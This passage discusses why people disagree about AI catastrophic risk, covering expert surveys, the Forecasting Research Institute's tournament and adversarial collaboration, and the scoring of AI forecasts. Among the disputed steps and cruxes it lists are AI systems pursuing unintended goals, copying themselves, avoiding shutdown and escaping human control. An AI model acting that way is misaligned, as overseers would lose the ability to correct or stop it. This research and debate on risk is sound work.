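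Field's survey gives little support to the idea that people doubt AI risk because of their salaries. If pay were a large part of the reason, people in industry should be much more dismissive than academics. They were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, but less inclined to think that we can always turn AIs off, and they disagreed more strongly than any other group with the claim that safety work wastes time. By the earlier calculation, a belief that is about as common among academics as in industry is weak evidence of bias in someone from industry. These results don't rule out bias, because Field didn't ask about shareholdings, the industry group was small, and academics may have their own reasons for wanting AI research to continue undisturbed.

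The respondents also do not divide neatly into believers and doubters. Overall, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in five agreed with both statements.

Field suggests that some doubt comes from not knowing the subject. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts statistically for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Among those who knew about "scalable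 oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

These figures have several possible explanations. Learning about the ideas may convince people, people who are already worried may go and learn about them, or the friends who teach someone the vocabulary may also teach her to be alarmed. One part of the survey should help decide between these, because Field randomly assigned each participant to read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and Field couldn't show that the warnings had any effect. That counts a little against the idea that doubters simply haven't heard the argument, though five minutes of reading is much less exposure than a year in a reading group.

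Still, the figures on familiarity are awkward for some doubters, because someone who has never met the main ideas behind an argument can hardly say he judged it on its merits. He may have a good reason for not examining it, as most of us do with astrology, but that reason is about what sort of argument it is, and he should say so. The more concerned respondents, on the other hand, knew slightly less about the mathematics of machine learning, which may matter when they judge what a future system could do.

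### White's party

White imagines a party where everybody believes a certain claim, *p*, because the host admits only people who already believe it, not because the guests persuaded one another. Learning that everyone there shares her belief therefore gives a guest no reason to worry that being at the party influenced her.

The fellowship in Field's survey may have attracted people who were already worried about AI, since those who think AI is harmless seldom apply to spend a summer working on AI safety. Selection could therefore explain the widest gap in the table more easily than it could explain the others.

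A membership list alone can't show whether a group persuaded its members or attracted people who already believed. Suppose a reading group has 100 members, of whom 90 are believers. If 85 of them already believed when they joined, the group converted five, and a believer picked at random has about a 6 per cent chance of being one of those. If only 20 already believed, the group converted 70, and the chance is 78 per cent. Telling these cases apart requires asking members what they believed before they joined. It would also help to find the people who left, because if members leave when they stop believing, a group can look unanimous without having persuaded anybody.

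If guests came to a party because they already held a belief, they didn't get it there, but they did get it from somewhere, possibly another party. A group that converts no one may also keep its members from changing their minds later. Similarly, an engineer who buys shares in an AI company because he thinks the danger is exaggerated didn't get his opinion from the shares, but he now has a reason to hold on to it.

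Some influences are harder to choose. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it in about 74. Nobody chooses a continent for a first degree because of a view about when that will happen, so White's host can't explain the gap. Something about where people grew up or studied probably affected what they expected or how they understood the question. But the researchers answered in 2016, before almost everything that people now argue about. The gap also concerns only when such machines will arrive, and a person can expect them early and still think them safe.

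### One believer and one doubter

An individual believer and doubter can do better than a survey, because they can look up their own histories. Suppose both agree that the case for catastrophe has five steps: AI systems will soon be able to do most skilled work, they will be able to act for long periods without supervision, some will pursue goals that nobody intended, people won't notice in time, and people who do notice won't be able to stop them. The believer gives each step an 85 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, which puts the whole case at 44 per cent. The doubter gives each step 50 per cent, which puts it at 3 per cent.

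These numbers reflect different standards. The believer trusts long speculative arguments more than the doubter does, so she accepts the product of her five estimates. He lowers his estimate for every step because he suspects that people who build such arguments overlook things. They also use different comparison cases. Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. Experts in one treat future AIs like software or other tools, as the doubter does, and those in the other treat them more like a new species, as the believer does.

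The third is the burden of proof. Where there is little evidence about a step, she asks whether anyone has shown it to be false, and he asks whether anyone has shown it to be true. Both are wrong to get a probability out of this, and neither needs an independence principle to see why. A burden of proof settles who must make the case before people act. An engineer may have to prove that a bridge is safe even though it very probably is, and nobody thinks that this makes the bridge likely to fall. Assume that they have corrected this mistake and are left with 44 and 3.

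To check herself, she has to set aside her estimates for the five steps, the comparison with a species, and her group's view of how far to trust such arguments. He has to set aside his own estimates, the comparison with software, and his department's low opinion of the subject. Under Vavova's principle, each of them then looks for independent reasons to think that they have gone wrong, and the facts that determine what they find may differ between the two.

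She finds an old list showing that 20 people joined her group undecided, as she did, and that 16 of them were believers after a year. In a seminar at another university, which read critics as well as supporters, only 6 of 20 undecided people became believers. People joined whichever was nearest, so White's host had nothing to do with it. If the other seminar shows what a fair reading would have done, then about 6 of the 16 would have been convinced anyway, and the other 10 believe because of the group. She can't tell whether she is one of the 6 or one of the 10. If she is one of the 10, a fair reading would have left her at around 5 per cent. Weighting her own estimate of 44 per cent and the 5 per cent by those chances gives about 20 per cent. But the other seminar may have been too hard on the argument. If she thinks that is just as likely, and that her own estimate would then be fine, she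 should settle halfway between 44 and 20, at 32 per cent.

His history is different, because he dismissed the subject as a student, years before he joined his department and longer still before he bought shares in an AI company. Neither his colleagues nor his shares can explain how he first came to his view. But some years ago he too made a list, of 20 things that AI might be able to do by now. He gave each an even chance, and AI can now do 15 of them. He can use this record without assuming anything about catastrophe.

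That record is evidence about the first two steps, which concern what AI systems can do. It is much weaker evidence about their goals or whether people could stop them. If he raises the first two steps from 50 per cent to 75 and leaves the rest alone, his overall estimate rises from 3 per cent to 7. Raising all five to 75 would bring it to 24, but nothing on the list supports that. He might also ask why he hadn't looked at the list for so long, and whether the shares were part of the reason.

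So she comes down 12 points and he goes up 4, though that more than doubles his estimate. They remain 25 points apart. These results depend on their histories. If she had been a believer before she joined, she could learn little about herself from the list of converts, and she might have no reason to move at all. If he had become a doubter in the month when a company gave him shares, he would have to think much harder about the three steps that his predictions don't cover. There is no reason to expect the two adjustments to be the same size, and a mediator who asked both to move ten points would be ignoring what they had found out.

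The figures are invented, and real people seldom have such tidy lists. But people who joined a group undecided can probably learn more from asking how it affects newcomers, and old predictions are probably more informative for people who have dismissed the subject for years.

### Employees who ask for restraint

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They seem to have spoken against their own interest, since people at such companies often own shares whose value depends on fast progress. A judgment that goes against an influence usually deserves more weight than one that follows it, so the signatures may look like better evidence than a statement from people with nothing to lose.

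One reply is that the signatories' incentives are mixed. A limit on the whole industry might cost a leading company little, or even protect it from rivals. Signing may impress colleagues, and talk about the technology's power may help to sell it. An employee who is already rich also has less to lose financially by acting on scruples than one who has just joined. These motives are possible but not obviously stronger than the motive to keep quiet, and a critic who relies on them should say which motive influenced which signatory.

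Suppose that 30 in 100 employees who think the danger is serious would sign such a letter, and only 1 in 100 of those who don't. A signature is then strong evidence that the signer believes the danger is serious, but much weaker evidence that she is right. Her company shares can't have given her that belief, but her colleagues might have. Some people also take jobs at AI companies because they are already worried, which makes those companies a little like White's party. To an outsider, the most informative signature would come from someone who arrived as a doubter, worked among colleagues who were mostly doubters, and changed her mind because of what she saw at work.

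Some employees who didn't sign the letter presumably think the danger is small. Others may agree with it but fear for their jobs, or may never sign letters. A long list of names shows that many employees are worried, but not what share of them are, unless someone also asks those who didn't sign.

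## Forecasts and structured debate as outside tests

People who worry that their friends shaped their standards can argue with opponents, or make predictions and see which come true. An opponent may catch mistakes that friends miss, and whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend on who shaped the forecaster's standards. People still need standards to judge an opponent's argument and to decide what a successful prediction shows, but they may need fewer of the standards in dispute. Researchers have tried both methods on AI risk.

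### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two ahead. The rest were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone argued again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

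The experts and superforecasters still disagreed at the end of the tournament, although the hope, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good predictions. In Rose Hadshar's summary, written with FRI, the median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert's was 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 2 and 12 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

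The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. It also reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that many participants arrived with a general view of how dangerous the world is, although someone who fears AI may also fear that it will help people make weapons.

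Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads, often with anonymous usernames, and one said that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the subject. Another commenter pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, and only 9 per cent of the superforecasters had.

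### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested debate under more favourable conditions in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises them. An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI recruited 11 doubters, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 believers. The believers were all experts recommended by effective altruists or by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

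| Group | Median hours spent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubters | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Believers | 31 | 25% | 20% |

The believers accounted for nearly all the change in percentage points, but the two groups moved about equally in odds. The believers' odds of catastrophe fell by a quarter, and the doubters' rose by a fifth. The believers' odds were still about 200 times the doubters' at the end, down from more than 300 times at the start. Many participants said that their changes had nothing to do with arguments they heard during the project.

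Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. The median believer expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median doubter in 2450.

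The gap nearly closed in forecasts for the next thousand years. The believers put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 40 per cent, and the doubters put it at 30 per cent. So some of the doubters thought AI posed a serious long-term danger, and many of them found even their low estimates for this century worrying.

FRI also found that the two groups had different standards. The doubters started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the believers started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The believers also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The doubters thought it unlikely that such arguments help anyone make forecasts.

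Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. But FRI expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between two typical participants. Evidence that would satisfy one side often wouldn't matter to the other. The believers' other top questions were mostly about whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the doubters' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

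### Stubbornness or different starting points?

Karger and colleagues think the tournament's result would be puzzling if participants had carefully weighed the evidence using Bayes' rule. They find it less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where a wrong forecast would not soon embarrass them. In support, they report that people with strong fears about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

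The first finding seems weak evidence of bias. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2045 should make calm forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding is better evidence, because these participants were definitely wrong about what other people thought. But someone can misjudge how many people share her fear without being wrong about the danger.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that two people who update perfectly must end up with the same probabilities if they start with the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and final probabilities. The proof doesn't show that lasting disagreement in this dispute is irrational, because it assumes identical priors. The paper calls that assumption problematic, and here it is plainly false, since the doubters and the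 believers started from different ideas of how often the world changes quickly.

With different priors, even perfect updating can make people look further apart. Suppose the median believer and the median doubter both learn something ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The believer should go from 25 per cent to 77, and the doubter from 0.1 per cent to about 1. They have responded identically to the same evidence, but the gap has grown from 25 points to 76. A debate may provide less evidence than that, since people who have followed the subject for years will have heard most of the arguments. FRI found that each side could summarise the other's case well, which is some evidence that participants weren't simply refusing to listen.

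Different priors explain why the arguments changed people's estimates so little, but not why the disagreement itself had so little effect. Each participant had just spent weeks with careful, well-informed people whose estimates differed from their own by a factor of a hundred or more. Someone who sets aside her own reasons needs independent grounds for thinking that her side is the reliable one. In 2023, both sides could offer such grounds, since the superforecasters had good records of prediction, though on other subjects, and the experts knew more about AI. Each side could think its own qualification mattered more, and its standards would tend to favour that answer.

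Both groups also treated their own peers' future opinions as highly informative. A friend's agreement should count for little, since the same influences probably shaped her standards. But a friend who changes her mind against her group's influence gives much better evidence, so participants would be sensible to take notice. They would have less reason to do so if one new influence, such as a popular book, changed all their friends' minds at once.

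The cruxes may eventually help to distinguish stubbornness from a difference in standards. Suppose a doubter wrote in 2023 that he would raise his estimate from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent if METR found the dangerous abilities. If METR finds them and he stays at 0.1 per cent, he has broken his own standard and can't claim to be applying a different one. If he moves to 1 per cent as he promised, it would be unfair to call him stubborn, even though his estimate is still far below the believers'.

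### Scoring the near-term predictions

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover language-model tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

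| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent tests, because they all depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, and someone who underestimated that improvement would get all four wrong. If they were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. It is fairer to treat them as something closer to a single test, which favours the experts by a factor of two to four.

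Both the experts and the superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected technology in general to move fast.

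Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than someone who simply assumed that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue.

When FRI compared participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero. This result matters most to the believer and the doubter, because it means neither can say that good judgement leads to their view. The believer could have said so if accurate forecasters had been much more worried than the rest, and the doubter could have if they had been much calmer.

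The scores do weaken one argument for doubt. A reader discussing FRI's second project argued that if a long argument fails to persuade smart people with good predictive records, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. This was reasonable when those records were the best evidence of the superforecasters' judgement, but their skill did not carry over well to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt with a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

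### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

People who expect very fast progress have made the opposite mistake. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and soon become far more capable than people. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the scenario's first year with what happened and estimates that progress went at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario had predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the graders call progress on it surprisingly slow.

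If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted speed, the scenario's runaway improvement would arrive between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders also expect slower growth in computing power and research staff, so they estimate it will arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This is a correction of a year or two, and their main fear remains.

They deserve some credit for grading themselves and reporting that they had predicted faster progress than occurred, since a verdict against one's own side is harder to explain by bias. But grading takes judgement. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, one of the scenario's authors wrote that the grade was arguably too harsh. After the scenario came out, a METR study had suggested that AI was helping programmers less in early 2025 than the authors had assumed, so their starting point was too high. Measured from the corrected starting point,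 AI's usefulness to programmers grew more during 2025 than the grade implies. A doubter could answer that getting the starting point wrong is also a mistake. Both points are right, because the speed of change is a separate question from how well the authors understood the present.

So the superforecasters expected too little and the scenario predicted too much. Doubters who quote only the second result, and believers who quote only the first, choose evidence as the death-penalty readers did.

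### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Even a perfect record of predicting AI capabilities would be weak evidence about whether AI will cause a disaster. The believers and doubters in FRI's second project already agreed that powerful AI was likely this century, so showing that it will arrive would leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

The tournament offers a more direct check. Afterwards, some participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the questions defined extinction slightly differently. Still, the experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and about six times with it. Both groups' estimates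 depend a good deal on AI capabilities, but most of the ratio between them has another source.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would be a poor way to test which group is right. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.35 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.01 per cent. Suppose someone starts out thinking that each group is equally likely to have the right figure. If 2030 arrives without such a catastrophe, her confidence in the superforecasters should rise from 50 per cent to about 50.1. For 2050 the estimates were 5 per cent and 0.73 per cent, and if no such catastrophe has happened by then, her confidence should still be only about 51 per cent. The changes are small because both groups think a safe outcome is much more likely than a catastrophe. A catastrophe would strongly favour the experts, but that evidence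 would come much too late.

For questions about distant years, FRI tried to avoid the delay with reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for correctly predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The 29 AI experts who estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 had a median of 3 per cent, while the five who scored in the top fifth had a median of 0.24 per cent.

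There is some evidence that people who are good at reciprocal scoring are also good at short-range forecasting. But superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that this may only be because they form a small social group and talk to each other a lot. Reciprocal scoring also compares a person's opinion with those of other people, who have been influenced too. If everyone in the tournament had learned the same mistake, the person who best predicted the others' answers would still win.

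### Who chooses the questions?

People's standards affect which predictions they decide to count. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people to forecast that year's developments. It explains that the survey helps to track something like the worldview behind *AI 2027*, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and then to danger. The survey's questions are sensible for anyone who shares that worldview. A doubter who thinks the hard part is getting AI to work in ordinary businesses would have asked different questions, and might not care who did well on these.

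The predictions in dispute are often harder to score than the others. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a well-known 2024 essay that forecast very fast progress. The essay claimed that secret American methods would keep a lasting lead, and the scorecard marks this as wrong because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. But it has to mark the predicted intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending. A critic can say that the essay has already failed, while an admirer can say that its central claims can't be judged yet. The scorecard can't show which of them is right until they agree on how much a mistake about Chinese competitors counts against a prediction about superintelligence.

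Even when both sides choose a question together, they may disagree about what would count as a yes. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report asked what would satisfy the METR crux's condition about an AI that keeps itself running. Would it be enough for copies of the AI to start new copies automatically when someone switches one off, or must the AI be able to break into secure computer systems and run there? The second is much harder, so if a doubter has it in mind and a believer has the first, they could watch the same demonstration in 2029 and both claim to have been right.

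One can also choose which forecasters to count. A commenter on the tournament noticed that some of the best performers in another forecasting contest gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that there were very few of these forecasters, and that someone who shares their worries was more likely to notice them.

### What a better test would need

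*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments about developments 6 to 24 months away, with a careful record of who is accurate. Short-term questions give quick results, and asking many of them reduces the effect of luck. But more questions about benchmark scores would mostly show again who understands capabilities. To be relevant to catastrophe, the questions have to cover the disputed steps, such as whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, whether their supervisors notice, and whether anyone can then stop them.

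The two sides would need to write the questions together and agree on a judge before anyone knows the answers. Each participant should write down in advance how much each answer would change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, so that the loser can't decide afterwards that the question wasn't important.

Suppose a believer and a doubter agree on ten warning signs that might appear within two years, chosen so that one doesn't make another more likely. The believer gives each sign a 30 per cent chance, and the doubter gives each 10 per cent. If three signs appear, that result is about 4.6 times as likely on the believer's figures as on the doubter's. If none appear, that result is about 12 times as likely on the doubter's figures. Either of them could lose, which makes this test fairer than waiting to see whether the world ends. But it only compares their forecasts of the warning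 signs, and each still needs a view about how often such signs lead to disasters.

A test could also examine one of the disputed standards directly. FRI asks whether people who trust long theoretical arguments are better or worse at forecasting, and whether the believers also trust such arguments on other subjects. One reader of its report pointed out that believers who trust long arguments only when they are about AI may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to, while those who trust them on every subject are at least consistent, though they may still be mistaken.

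Another reader suggested that believers need long arguments because they must explain how an unprecedented disaster would happen, while someone who predicts that tomorrow will be like today can point to the past. That may explain the difference, but as a third reader replied, a case isn't more likely to be true because it is harder to make.

When the believer and the doubter counted 40 old arguments, they were already testing this derived standard, but their colleagues might have influenced which arguments they chose. Researchers could reduce that problem by collecting several hundred multi-step arguments about future prices, elections, epidemics and inventions. People with no stake in AI would rate each argument before its outcome was known. If even the highly rated arguments usually turned out wrong, the believer could still say that the argument about AI is better than the others. But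 she would need to show that people who hadn't learned from her friends how to judge arguments also rate it more highly.
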